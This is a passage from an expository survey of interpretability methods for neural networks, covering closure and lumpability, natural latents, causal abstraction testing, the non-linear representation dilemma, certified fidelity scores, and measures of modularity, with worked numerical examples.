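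*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. Forty molecules have more than a trillion possible arrangements. But if z of them are in the left chamber, the chance that the next step removes one is qz/40, whichever molecules they are. The count, which has only 41 possible values, therefore screens off the identities of the molecules completely. The paper notes that this property, called lumpability, is the exception among ways of grouping states.

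Rosas and colleagues compare a self-contained macro-variable to software. The result of the command c = a + b depends on the values of a and b, but not on the condition of individual transistors. They define three forms of self-containment:

- Under informational closure, the history of the micro-state adds nothing to predictions of the macro-variable's future beyond what its own history provides. This is a leak of zero.
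- Causal closure involves two groupings. One puts together all micro-histories that give the same odds for the macro-variable's future, and the other does the same for histories of the macro-variable. Closure holds if the groups match one to one.
- Computational closure compares the smallest models that can predict each level's future from that level's own past. It holds if merging states of the micro-level model gives the macro-level model.

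Informational and causal closure are provably equivalent, and both imply computational closure if the macro-variable depends only on the current micro-state. The converse is false, as a system with four states shows. From states 1 and 3, the system moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability. From 2 and 4, it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. Let block A contain states 1 and 2, and block B states 3 and 4. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of blocks looks like a series of fair coin tosses. The smallest model of a fair coin has one state. Merging all the states of the micro-level model produces that same model, so computational closure holds. But the exact state determines the next block, which is A after 1 or 3 and B after 2 or 4. Informational closure therefore fails, with a leak of 1 bit, the largest possible with two blocks.

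The blocks behave like a coin only because of the starting probabilities. If the system starts in state 1, the next block is always A. This is an example of weak lumpability, which requires the blocks to form a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution. Rosas and colleagues show that informational closure corresponds to strong lumpability of the micro-level model's states, under some technical conditions, while computational closure corresponds to weak lumpability. Informational closure is more relevant to explaining how a network works, because a change in the mix of inputs can destroy computational closure.

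Despite its name, causal closure is defined using conditional probabilities. Rosas and colleagues say that it supports conclusions about interventions only if the system is fully observed or those probabilities stay the same under intervention. Data in which b is always 0 would not meet this requirement.

They also work out one neural case, the Hopfield network, in which neurons are either on (+1) or off (−1) and the connections store a few patterns. A network of 1,000 neurons might store five patterns. Each neuron's input is a weighted sum of all the neurons' activity, but the rule that sets the weights makes this sum depend on only five numbers, each measuring how closely the current activity matches one pattern. These five overlaps screen off the individual neurons from everything that happens next, because the weights respond to only five directions in the activity. The same would hold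 for a layer in a trained network if the weights that read from it responded to only a few directions, but training doesn't ensure that they do. Ustaomeroglu and Qu look for a summary of a language model's activations that predicts the next summary, which can be seen as a search for approximate informational closure.

### Natural latents

Two people, or a person and an AI system, might make the same predictions about the world using entirely different internal concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) use screening off to look for conditions under which one side can be sure that its concept translates into the other's terms.

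Work on natural latents treats a concept as a hidden variable, or latent, Λ, that explains what two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, have in common. Λ satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so that Λ screens off each part from the other in Reichenbach's sense. It satisfies redundancy if either part alone is enough to determine Λ. A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent, because a thermometer gives the same reading in either of two distant regions, and once you know the temperature, knowing about the molecules in one region tells you almost nothing about those in the other.

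Their main theorem is that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. Both parts contain the redundant information, and everything the parts share has to pass through the mediator, so the mediator must contain it too. Suppose Alice's concept is a natural latent, and Bob makes the same predictions about the two parts. Then any concept Bob uses that satisfies mediation determines Alice's. No other kind of concept gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could always use either X₁ or X₂ as his mediator, so Alice's concept must be computable from each one alone, which is the redundancy condition.

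The theorem also holds approximately. With two parts, the mediation error is the leak between them, I(X₁; X₂ | Λ). The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the redundant variable that remains after seeing only one part. Given the mediator, the uncertainty about the redundant variable is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Wentworth and Lorell calculate this bound for a coin of unknown bias tossed in two batches of 1,000. The bias is an exact mediator, so the mediation error is zero. The majority result of the first batch is nearly redundant because the second batch usually has the same majority, and the redundancy error is 0.058 bits. Given the bias, the uncertainty about the first batch's majority is therefore at most about 0.12 bits. The bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches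 of 500.

Natural latents don't always exist. If two fair bits agree 90% of the time, any variable computable with certainty from either bit alone must be constant, and a constant doesn't explain why the bits agree. Allowing approximation doesn't help much. If Λ is the first bit, the redundancy error is 0.47 bits, and if Λ is constant, the mediation error is 0.53 bits.

In a network, the two parts might be an early and a late layer. "Dog present" would be a natural latent only if it could be read from each layer and the layers shared no other information. Normally they would also share information about the breed, the dog's position and the background, so mediation would fail. A latent that included all of this might qualify, but it would be a much longer summary.

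A more basic objection is that redundancy rules out properties that are spread over many parts. Rosas and colleagues give the example of a ring of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if there is an odd number of 1s among itself and its two neighbours, and 0 otherwise. Whether the total number of 1s is odd or even never changes, because each 1 is counted three times and three is odd. This parity is informationally closed, so its current value predicts its future perfectly and the individual cells add nothing. But if the cells start at random, seeing all but one of them reveals nothing about the parity, so no division of the ring into parts makes the parity redundant.

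The two parts could instead be the whole ring at two successive steps. Each part then reveals the parity, but mediation fails because the first state determines every detail of the second. Meeting the natural latent conditions is therefore good evidence that a concept will translate, but a network may rely on a property that doesn't meet them.

### Measurements in trained networks

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, measured a related quantity during training. Their network had 500 recurrent neurons with fixed random connections. Training adjusted only a narrow layer, called the bottleneck, and the final readout. The network had to predict the next step of a ten-dimensional signal that came from a three-dimensional system, such as the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos. They summarized the bottleneck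 in three numbers, V, and calculated

Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σᵢ I(Yᵢ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where Yᵢ,ₜ is the activity of neuron i at step t. Ψ is high when the summary predicts its own future well and single neurons predict it poorly. It fell early in training and then rose to a maximum, while the prediction error fell throughout. After training, errors were lower where V predicted its own future well. With that held constant, they were also lower where the individual neurons predicted it poorly. The networks that generalized best thus had summaries spread over many neurons, which is the kind of property that a redundancy test on single neurons would miss.

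Ψ doesn't measure a leak, though. It subtracts each neuron's information separately, so it subtracts information that several neurons share more than once and can be negative even for a summary that leaks nothing. It can also be positive when all 500 neurons together would predict the summary's future better than the summary does. Finding the leak would require comparing V with the full set of neurons. Rajpal and Goodman's estimates also capture only linear relationships, so they would miss the XOR leak.

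The result for Hopfield networks is derived from a formula for the weights. Wentworth and Lorell apply their theorem to coins, dice and gases rather than to networks. Rosas and colleagues say their framework is hard to apply to data from large systems, mainly because even the smallest predictive models may be very large.

The leak is much easier to estimate for a single feature and a simple label. Since the network determines the label, researchers only need to sort test images into narrow bands by their dog value and calculate how uncertain the label is within each band. Bands that are too wide make the leak look larger than it is. The leak is harder to estimate for a continuous outcome, such as the activation of a later neuron. Without noise or rounding, even a slight dependence on the detail usually makes the conditional mutual information infinite, so the estimate depends on how coarsely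 researchers round. Test images also can't reveal the effect of a state that never occurs in them. To detect that effect, researchers have to set the activations themselves, which is far easier in a neural network than in a gas.

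## Causal abstraction: testing a summary by intervening

Setting activations by hand can expose a leak that no test image would reveal. But an explanation of a network usually includes several macro-variables, with a rule for how each one affects the next, and any of those rules could be wrong. Causal abstraction is a standard for testing the whole explanation at once by intervening on both the network and the explanation and checking that the two still match.

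### The definition

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out the definition in these terms:

- The low-level model L is the network, treated as a set of variables (its activations), each with a function that calculates it from earlier ones.
- The high-level model H has the same form but fewer variables, such as "the first two shapes match".
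- The map τ gives each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap, and a rule for calculating its value from theirs. Some low-level variables may belong to no group.
- An intervention i fixes one or more groups in L at chosen values, overriding their usual functions. The matching intervention ω(i) fixes the corresponding variables in H.

H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every such intervention,

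τ(result of running L under i) = result of running H under ω(i)

Intervening and then summarising must therefore give the same answer as summarising and then intervening.

This requirement contains the interventional form of screening off. H gives one prediction for each macro-value, so micro-states that share a macro-value must have the same effects. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call this the abstract invariance condition. Total cholesterol violates this condition because it combines HDL, which lowers the rate of heart disease, with LDL, which raises it.

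In their numerical example, one cheap insurance plan leads to an approved claim 90% of the time and another 10%, so "buying a cheap plan" has no definite effect. They fix this by treating it as a random draw from the plans it covers. This makes the high-level model consistent, but lower-level details still leak in. One insurer mostly sells the good cheap plan and the other mostly sells the bad one, so a cheap plan from the first leads to approval 74% of the time and one from the second 26%. The insurer therefore makes a difference when we know only that the plan is cheap, even though it makes none once we know the exact plan.

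### A network that adds three digits

Suppose a network receives three digits, a, b and c, and has three hidden neurons:

h₁ = 2a + b, h₂ = a + 2b, h₃ = c

output = (h₁ + h₂)/3 + h₃

The output is always a + b + c. In the proposed explanation, the network computes one intermediate variable, S = a + b, and then adds c. The map assigns h₁ and h₂ to S by the rule S = (h₁ + h₂)/3.

We can test the explanation with the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). On the second input, S is 9. If we run the explanation on the first input but set S to 9, it predicts 9 + 3 = 12. The matching intervention in the network copies h₁ = 13 and h₂ = 14 from the second input into the run on the first. The network then outputs (13 + 14)/3 + 3 = 12. Its output matches the prediction for all million pairs of inputs.

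Suppose we add a neuron h₄ = a and change the output to h₂/2 + h₄/2 + h₃. The network still adds correctly, and S can still be read perfectly from h₁ and h₂. But the same swap gives 7 + 0.5 + 3 = 10.5 instead of 12, because the old value of a reaches the output through h₄. Neither a probe for S nor a test of the network's answers would detect this leak.

### Scoring the swaps

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output the high-level model predicts. It is 100% for the first adding network and 10% for the second, because in the second a swap succeeds only when both inputs have the same first digit.

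In trained networks, high-level variables seldom correspond to separate groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, so that two matching pairs or two mismatched pairs count as "yes". Researchers could not find separate groups of neurons for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches". They found both variables after rotating the layer's activation space, which replaces the neuron axes with new ones. The usual method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation by gradient descent. It adjusts the axes until swapping activations along them produces the predicted outputs, then measures accuracy on held-out pairs of inputs.

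New axes also allow more explanations to pass. In the first adding network, (2h₁ − h₂)/3 equals a and (2h₂ − h₁)/3 equals b. If we use these as the variables and group b with c, an explanation that adds b and c first passes every swap too. A score of 100% therefore doesn't show which sum the network computes first, or even that it computes one sum before another.

Interchange intervention accuracy also leaves much untested. It compares only final outputs, so the high-level model may be wrong about the steps in between. It normally uses only values that some real input produces. And it never disturbs the neurons outside the map, although the explanation implies that they are inactive.

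### A benchmark with known answers

A test of explanations is hard to judge without knowing which explanations are correct. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents ten systems with accepted high-level explanations, along with incorrect versions of those explanations. The systems are a gas, a predator and prey population, heat flow in one and in two dimensions, a magnet, a gene network, a logic circuit, a transistor circuit, the 6502 microprocessor and a small transformer. The transformer is the only neural network, and its weights came from a compiler rather than training.

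One study compared more than thirty metrics for judging explanations of a system. Some check whether the explanation reproduces the system's outputs, others whether it responds to inputs in the same way, and others whether its variables can be read from the system's internal states. No metric of these three kinds reliably separated correct explanations from incorrect ones, and several gave correct explanations poor scores. Metrics based on causal abstraction did best, though some of those also failed.

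Their own metric, the Causal Abstraction Error, is the average disagreement between the two models over many random interventions. One version works from the top down:

1. Choose one or more high-level variables and a random value for each.
2. Choose a random micro-state that has those values.
3. In some of the trials, also overwrite the variables outside the map with noise. The high-level prediction stays the same, because the explanation treats them as inactive.
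4. Run both models and measure the distance between their results.

In the adding network, setting S to 9 allows any h₁ and h₂ that add up to 27, including 27 and 0, a pair that no two digits produce. A bottom-up version starts from a random micro-state and summarises it. Both versions give zero for the same explanations, but they can give different scores to a faulty one.

An average error is easy to estimate, but a rare, total failure barely raises it. Schooltink and Zennaro (2026), in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, define error more strictly, as the largest distance between the two routes over all choices of high-level variables.

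### Six ways to be wrong

Méloux and colleagues also designed six faulty explanations that ordinary observation would not expose. They ran each metric 100 times on the correct and the faulty version and checked for a significant difference in the scores:

| The fault | Interchange intervention accuracy | Causal Abstraction Error without step 3 | Full Causal Abstraction Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An omitted resource changes the final number of prey | Missed | Missed | Detected |
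| Two omitted variables can switch the output on when they differ (XOR) | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| The explanation has m = 3x instead of m = 2x, and a later error cancels this one | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| In the explanation m causes y, but in the system x causes both | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| The explanation is wrong only about a state that no input produces | Detected | Detected | Detected |
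| In the explanation x causes both m and y, but in the system m causes y | Missed | Detected | Detected |

The first three misses in the interchange column are expected, because no swap disturbs an omitted variable and two errors that cancel leave the output correct. The results in the last two rows are surprising. A standard interchange intervention should miss the fault in the second-to-last row, because it can't put the system into a state that no input produces. It should catch the fault in the last row, because copying m from another input changes y in the system but not in the explanation. The benchmark's implementation probably chooses values differently from the standard one, so these two results are weaker evidence about interchange interventions as researchers normally use them.

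Disturbing the omitted parts raised the error for the missing resource from near zero to near one. But the evidence that this step helps comes mainly from two faults that Méloux and colleagues designed to require it. Only two of the ten systems, the logic circuit and the gene network, have variables outside the map, so the step does nothing for the other eight. The step can also make a wrong explanation harder to tell from the correct one. This happened when the explanation was wrong only about an unreachable state, because the added noise sometimes raised the correct explanation's error too.

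For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a faulty explanation almost every time, although the gas needed more. The number depends mainly on how rarely the fault appears. Méloux and colleagues tested this with transformers compiled to rank the items in a list. Their faulty explanation gave the wrong rank only when the first item was the smallest, which happens in 1/ℓ of lists with ℓ items. Detecting it 95% of the time took about 2.5ℓ interventions. In general, the number of interventions needed to detect an error on a fraction p of inputs is proportional to 1/p, whatever the size of the network. By this rule, an error on one input in 10,000 would take about 25,000 interventions to detect, and random sampling would probably never find a fault that depends on one secret phrase.

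### When any network matches any algorithm

All of these tests take the map as given. If researchers can choose any map, a perfect score can be meaningless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak conditions, for any algorithm and any network that perform the same task, some map matches one to the other. The proof covers only interventions that, like interchange interventions, use values produced by running the algorithm or the network on inputs. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text, and the network must be large enough to fit the algorithm's variables. Every layer must also keep enough information to identify the input and have states that lead to each possible output.

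Roughly, the match exists because a layer that identifies the input also determines the value of anything calculated from it. A complicated enough map can compute the algorithm's variables and then produce a new state that makes the rest of the network give the required answer, in which case the algorithm is in the map rather than in the network.

Sutter and colleagues show that such maps not only exist but can be learned. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The high-level model's one intermediate variable records the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even on models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because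 it assumes that the network gives correct answers.

Flexible maps also removed evidence about where a network stores its variables. In a small network trained to compare two pairs, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that that layer no longer holds the variables in a simple form. Non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer. But they stayed at about 50% for an explanation in which the network simply carries forward the first object, apparently because they were still not flexible enough.

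The non-linear representation dilemma is that a test that allows only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in a more complicated way, while a test that allows any map is almost certain to succeed.

### Restricting the map or demanding generalisation

One reply is to keep the map simple. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is independent reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, they think researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity. Their results give some support to linear maps. During the largest Pythia model's training, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task, while an eight-layer non-linear map was almost perfect from the start. But they admit they can't make this a formal argument, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself,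 so linear maps may also do part of the task. Even with linear maps, two different explanations of the adding network pass the test.

Geiger and colleagues accept even the contrived matches as genuine, in a minimal sense. A map that passes gives control over the network, because it specifies which change to the activations will produce each result that the algorithm predicts. But it may not give a good explanation, which should also predict what the network will do on untested inputs. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

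An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. When the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, the non-linear map had low accuracy. It had apparently learned about particular names rather than a general variable for their order. Ordinary held-out sentences had not revealed this because they used the same names as the training sentences.

Even a simple map needs to be tested on varied inputs. The LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives an example in which two inputs are always both 0 or both 1. An abstraction can pass on these cases while naming the wrong input as the cause of the output, then fail when the two differ. How well simplified models hold up on new inputs is a larger empirical question, but failure on those inputs gives researchers a reason to reject a map other than that it looks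 contrived.

### Certificates for a score

Even with a sensible map, an accuracy based on a few thousand swaps is only an estimate. Researchers may also check the score as swaps accumulate and stop when it looks good, which makes ordinary error margins too narrow. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides margins that remain valid however often someone checks the score. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers. The method then gives a lower limit for the average score over that whole population, with a chosen confidence such as 95%.

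If the number of tests, n, is fixed in advance, a standard formula gives a margin of error of √(ln 40 / (2n)) at 95% confidence. A margin of 0.05 takes about 740 tests, and a margin of 0.01 about 18,400. Asiaee's more efficient method works like a series of bets against each possible value of the true average. It rules out a value once the bets against it have multiplied the bettor's money by twenty, because the chance of that ever happening is at most 5% if the value is correct. This method takes fewer tests when the scores vary little.

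Asiaee tested the method on a network that reads handwritten digits, comparing it with simplified versions that kept only some of the 512 neurons in one layer. Each test replaced the activations of randomly chosen kept neurons with their activations on another image. The best version kept 256 neurons. When each had a 10% chance of being replaced, this version agreed with the full network 99% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify at least 90% agreement, compared with 1,141 for the simpler method. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 69%, and none of the simplified networks could be certified at 90%.

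These figures describe the same pair of networks, so "90% faithful" has no meaning until someone specifies the interventions. Asiaee also stresses that a certificate makes the estimate reliable but doesn't show that the explanation captures the network's causal structure. For example, the untrained language models that Sutter and colleagues matched perfectly to an algorithm could receive an excellent certificate.

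### States the network never reaches

The fall from 99% to 69% has two possible explanations. The simplified network may omit detail that matters, and harsher swaps expose the omission. Or the swaps may create states so unlike those of any real image that neither network's response to them is very informative. If half the activations come from a 3 and half from a 7, the mixture may not correspond to any digit.

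Swapping values can put a network in a state that no real input would produce, even when each value comes from a real input. This never happens in the adding network, because copying S from (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) gives the same state as running it on (4, 5, 3). In an image classifier, copying the dog value from a photograph of a dog into a run on a photograph of a lorry may produce such a state. Later neurons that are normally inactive might then become active. They could make an explanation fail the test, or pass it by happening to produce the predicted answer.

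The Causal Abstraction Error is designed to test states further from the ordinary, including micro-states and noise that may never arise naturally. Two of the six faults show up only under this kind of test. The XOR path has no effect until something disturbs the omitted variables separately, and the error about an unreachable state affects no real input. Méloux and colleagues count both as failures of the explanation, but someone who only wants to know why the network gave its usual answers might reasonably disagree.

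Asiaee recommends reporting results for both mild and severe interventions. Swaps that keep the network close to its normal states seem the fairer test when the goal is to explain behaviour on ordinary inputs. Someone who plans to edit the network, or who expects an attacker to search for unusual inputs, also needs the severe interventions, because the edit or attack may create the same abnormal states.

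## Modularity: whether a network divides into separable parts

Researchers usually explain how a network does one thing, such as adding two numbers, and leave out the parts that do other things. This is safe if the parts work separately, because the state of an omitted part then doesn't affect the ability being explained.

A network has structural modularity if its neurons form groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. It has functional modularity if removing one part harms one ability and spares another.

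### Groups of strongly connected neurons

Consider a network with six neurons in three layers: A1 and B1, then A2 and B2, then A3 and B3. Between adjacent layers, the weight is 0.9 for two neurons with the same letter and 0.1 for two with different letters. The obvious division is into an A group and a B group. The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how good that division is:

n-cut = Σᵢ (weight of connections leaving group i) / (total weight attached to neurons in group i)

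The denominator counts each connection inside the group twice, once for each end. Group A's internal connections have a total weight of 1.8 and its outgoing connections have a total weight of 0.4, so its fraction is 0.4 / (2 × 1.8 + 0.4) = 0.1. Group B's fraction is the same, so the n-cut is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of connection weight that leaves a group, which is 10%. If we instead put A1, B2 and A3 in one group and the other neurons in the second, the n-cut is 1.8 and the average share is 90%.

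The formula for graph modularity, the Q that Clune and colleagues used, is

Q = Σᵢ [(weight inside group i) / m − (total weight attached to group i / 2m)²]

Here m is the total weight of the network's connections, which is 4, and the squared term is the share of that weight expected within a group by chance. The A and B groups give Q = 2 × (1.8/4 − (4/8)²) = 0.4, and the mixed groups give −0.4.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, calculated the n-cut of trained image classifiers, using an algorithm that looked for the best division into 12 groups. A network can get a low score merely because a few of its weights are large. They therefore shuffled the weights within each layer and repeated the calculation. Converted into the average share of connection weight that leaves a group, some of their results were:

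| Network | Trained weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 84% | 85% |
| Same, with 90% of weights pruned | 74% | 77% |
| Same, pruned and trained with dropout | 70% | 77% |
| Same, pruned and trained with an L1 penalty | 84% | 23% |
| VGG-16, photographs | 65% | 68% |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 34% | 35% |
| Inception-V3, photographs | 24% | 24% |

Before training, 85–87% of the connection weight in the fully connected networks left its group. In every run, those trained without weight penalties were more clustered than all 50 of their shuffled versions, so the effect is real but small. Even with pruning and dropout (switching off random neurons during training), 70% of the weight leaves its group, far more than in Simon's nearly decomposable matrices. Inception-V3 scores as far more modular, but nearly all of that comes from its architecture,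 since shuffling hardly changes the score. Small convolutional networks, a standard design for images, were mostly no more clustered than their shuffled versions.

The L1 result is hard to reconcile with Shi and colleagues' small networks, where a similar penalty separated the tasks. This may be partly because the n-cut is unreliable when few weights remain. Filan and colleagues sometimes found scores near zero because a handful of neurons had become disconnected from the rest, and they retrained those networks.

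Any clustering seems to come from learning something. Networks that memorised 3,000 random images with random labels became more clustered, but networks trained on 60,000 such images couldn't memorise them and became no more clustered than they were before training.

The weights also don't reliably show what a network does. If we double the weights and the offset that feed a ReLU neuron and halve its outgoing weights, the network behaves exactly as before, but its n-cut usually changes. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) therefore measured the damage from removing each group of neurons and compared it with the damage from removing 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. The groups found by clustering were disproportionately often among the most damaging to remove, but on average they weren't always more damaging than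 random ones. In the later thesis *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), Filan likewise concludes that some, but not all, of the groups found by clustering are important. A fall in overall accuracy also doesn't show which ability a group supports.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have the same problem when they study brain damage. Some patients can no longer recognise faces but still recognise objects. This doesn't establish that the brain handles the two separately, because recognising faces might be harder, so that any damage would affect it first. A patient with different damage who recognises faces but not objects rules out this explanation, and the two cases together are called a double dissociation.

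Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, ran what amounts to this test on individual weights. They regarded neurons as little more than wires, which two computations can share even if they use different weights. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a network on the whole task and freeze its weights.
2. For one subtask, learn a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. The training favours good performance on the subtask and penalises keeping weights, so what survives is a small subnetwork that can do the subtask.
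3. Invert the mask, which deletes that subnetwork and keeps everything else, and test what the network can still do.

In one experiment, a network had to calculate a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. Deleting the weights for a + b reduced accuracy on that sum from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on c + d fell only to 94%. Deleting the weights for c + d reduced accuracy to 21% on that sum and 92% on a + b. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, the separation was almost perfect.

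This double dissociation is between two copies of the same operation, because the network had learned addition twice. It therefore had no single addition module, and understanding how it added a and b would not necessarily explain how it added c and d. When another network had to add or multiply the same inputs, the two operations shared weights mainly in the first and last layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the computations are alike.

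Another of their experiments found something closer to a leak. They trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves, using data that covered all the combinations. They then learned a mask from a set of examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The masked network did badly on combinations that included "jump", even though the examples contained the other actions in all their combinations. The original network had therefore been using extra weights for particular combinations. An explanation in terms of general rules, such as "repeat the named action", would omit those weights even though they affect the output.

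A mask can create an ability as well as reveal one, which is a problem for the method. Zhou and colleagues showed in 2019 that deleting the right weights makes an untrained network classify handwritten digits far better than chance. This is less of a problem for the inverted masks, because nobody trained them to preserve the other subtask.

### Separate subspaces in shared neurons

Deleting neurons or weights can miss a separation that lies along other directions in activation space. Suppose two neurons store the quantities a and b as h₁ = a + 0.6b and h₂ = 0.8b. Later layers can recover a as h₁ − 0.75h₂, and b as 1.25h₂. Removing the second neuron erases b, but it also distorts a, because later layers can no longer subtract the 0.6b in h₁. Rotating the axes doesn't fix this, because a change in a moves the activations along (1, 0), a change in b moves them along (0.6, 0.8), and those directions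 aren't perpendicular. But if we use a and b as the coordinates, we can set either to zero and convert back to h₁ and h₂ without changing the other.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, by Saha, Bergen and Khosla, turns this into three nested levels of modularity. At each level, a map Q converts the activations into a subspace for function A, a subspace for function B and a residual that holds everything else:

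- Unit-level modularity allows Q only to reorder the neurons, so each function must have neurons of its own.
- Orthogonal modularity allows any rotation.
- Linear modularity allows any invertible linear map, with a limit on how much more it can stretch some directions than others.

For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained Q so that a linear readout could perform each task from its own subspace. They then ran the network on new trials, set one subspace to zero at every time step and measured the accuracy. The dissociation index is

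index = max(0, smaller targeted drop − larger collateral drop)

When the subspace for task A or task B is removed, the targeted drop is the accuracy lost on that task, and the collateral drop is the accuracy lost on the other.

One set of networks received noisy evidence about both motion and colour, along with a signal for which of the two to report. The average accuracies were:

| Subspace removed | Motion | Colour |
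|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller targeted drop is 31.4 points and the larger collateral drop is 3.6, which gives an index of about 0.28. Guessing would be right half the time, so the index couldn't have been much above 0.37. Removing the residual lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points. The two abilities are therefore largely separate from each other but not from the rest of the network, so an explanation that described only the two subspaces would omit something both tasks need.

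The removal step matters because a direction can predict the evidence well even when removing it barely changes accuracy. Saha and colleagues also used a simpler method, in which they found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the evidence for each task. These directions accounted for about 77% of the variation in the motion evidence and 76% in the colour evidence, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

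Their main result comes from networks of 256 neurons trained on 11 tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report the stronger of two stimuli. Earlier researchers had found specialised neurons in such networks when the activation function was softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. They found no such structure with tanh, which levels off at −1 and +1. The indices for this pair of tasks, with the motion and colour networks for comparison, were:

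| Network | Neurons | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 tasks, softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 11 tasks, tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Motion and colour, tanh | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

In the 11-task tanh network, even a search for the best assignment of neurons to tasks reached an index of only 0.08, so examining the network neuron by neuron would miss the separation. In the softplus network, the linear map did slightly worse than the rotation. Every rotation is a linear map, so the search evidently doesn't always find the best map, and a low index doesn't prove that there is no separation.

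Saha and colleagues also looked for separate subspaces in vision and language models. In vision models, they tried to separate an image's content from its style, using photographs redrawn in the style of various paintings. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 16 times as often as its neighbours in the content subspace did. For content, the ratio was 5. With a rotation, the ratios were 7 and 2.6, and with a reordering of neurons, both were close to 1, where 1 means no separation. Most other vision models gave similar results, but the ResNets showed hardly any separation at any level. Three language models, with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, showed the same pattern for grammar and meaning.

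These results come from retrieval experiments, which check which images or sentences end up close together in each subspace. The abstract mentions ablation, but the experiments don't remove the content subspace and test whether the model can still recognise objects. The paper lists that test as a next step. The results for meaning may also partly reflect vocabulary, since paraphrases often share words.

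### Would the search succeed anywhere?

Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible non-linear map can match almost any network to almost any algorithm. Linear maps are much more limited, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions they still have so much freedom that a search for separate subspaces might find them even in a network that isn't modular.

Several controls address this worry. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.26. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts scored 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. Tasks that share a computation also failed to separate. When one task was to compare two stimuli and the other was to make the same comparison after a delay, the index never exceeded 0.05, even with the most favourable settings. In the vision model, randomly reassigned labels produced no separation,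 and neither did an attempt to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit it showed, which the content determines.

The shuffled labels provide only limited evidence of modularity. If two different weighted sums of a layer's activations give the quantities a and b, there is always a linear map that makes those sums separate coordinates, as in the example with two neurons. Shuffled labels fail because no weighted sum of the activations gives them. The control shows that the method can't produce information the activations lack, but for a single layer, "linearly modular" may mean little more than that a probe can read both properties. Limiting how much the map can stretch one direction relative to another makes the claim stronger, though not by much if the limit is loose. Some of the maps for the vision model stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another.

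This objection applies mainly to the vision and language results. In the recurrent networks, the altered activations had to keep driving the network's own computation for many time steps, which isn't guaranteed just because information can be read from them. If the search succeeds wherever the information is present, it is also hard to explain why it failed for tasks with a shared computation.

### A contract for separable classifiers

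Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, ask whether a trained classifier can be replaced by separate components, one for each class. Each component is a copy of the network with some units deleted, and the class whose component gives the highest score wins. A network is decompositional if the components satisfy a contract:

- On borderline inputs, the combined components disagree with the original network at most 10% of the time. The borderline inputs are the 20% with the smallest gap between the two highest class scores.
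- For any two components, the units they share make up at most half of the units that either of them uses.
- Each component drops at least 30% of the original units.

The contract concentrates on borderline inputs because a damaged network can keep nearly all of its average accuracy while changing its answers there.

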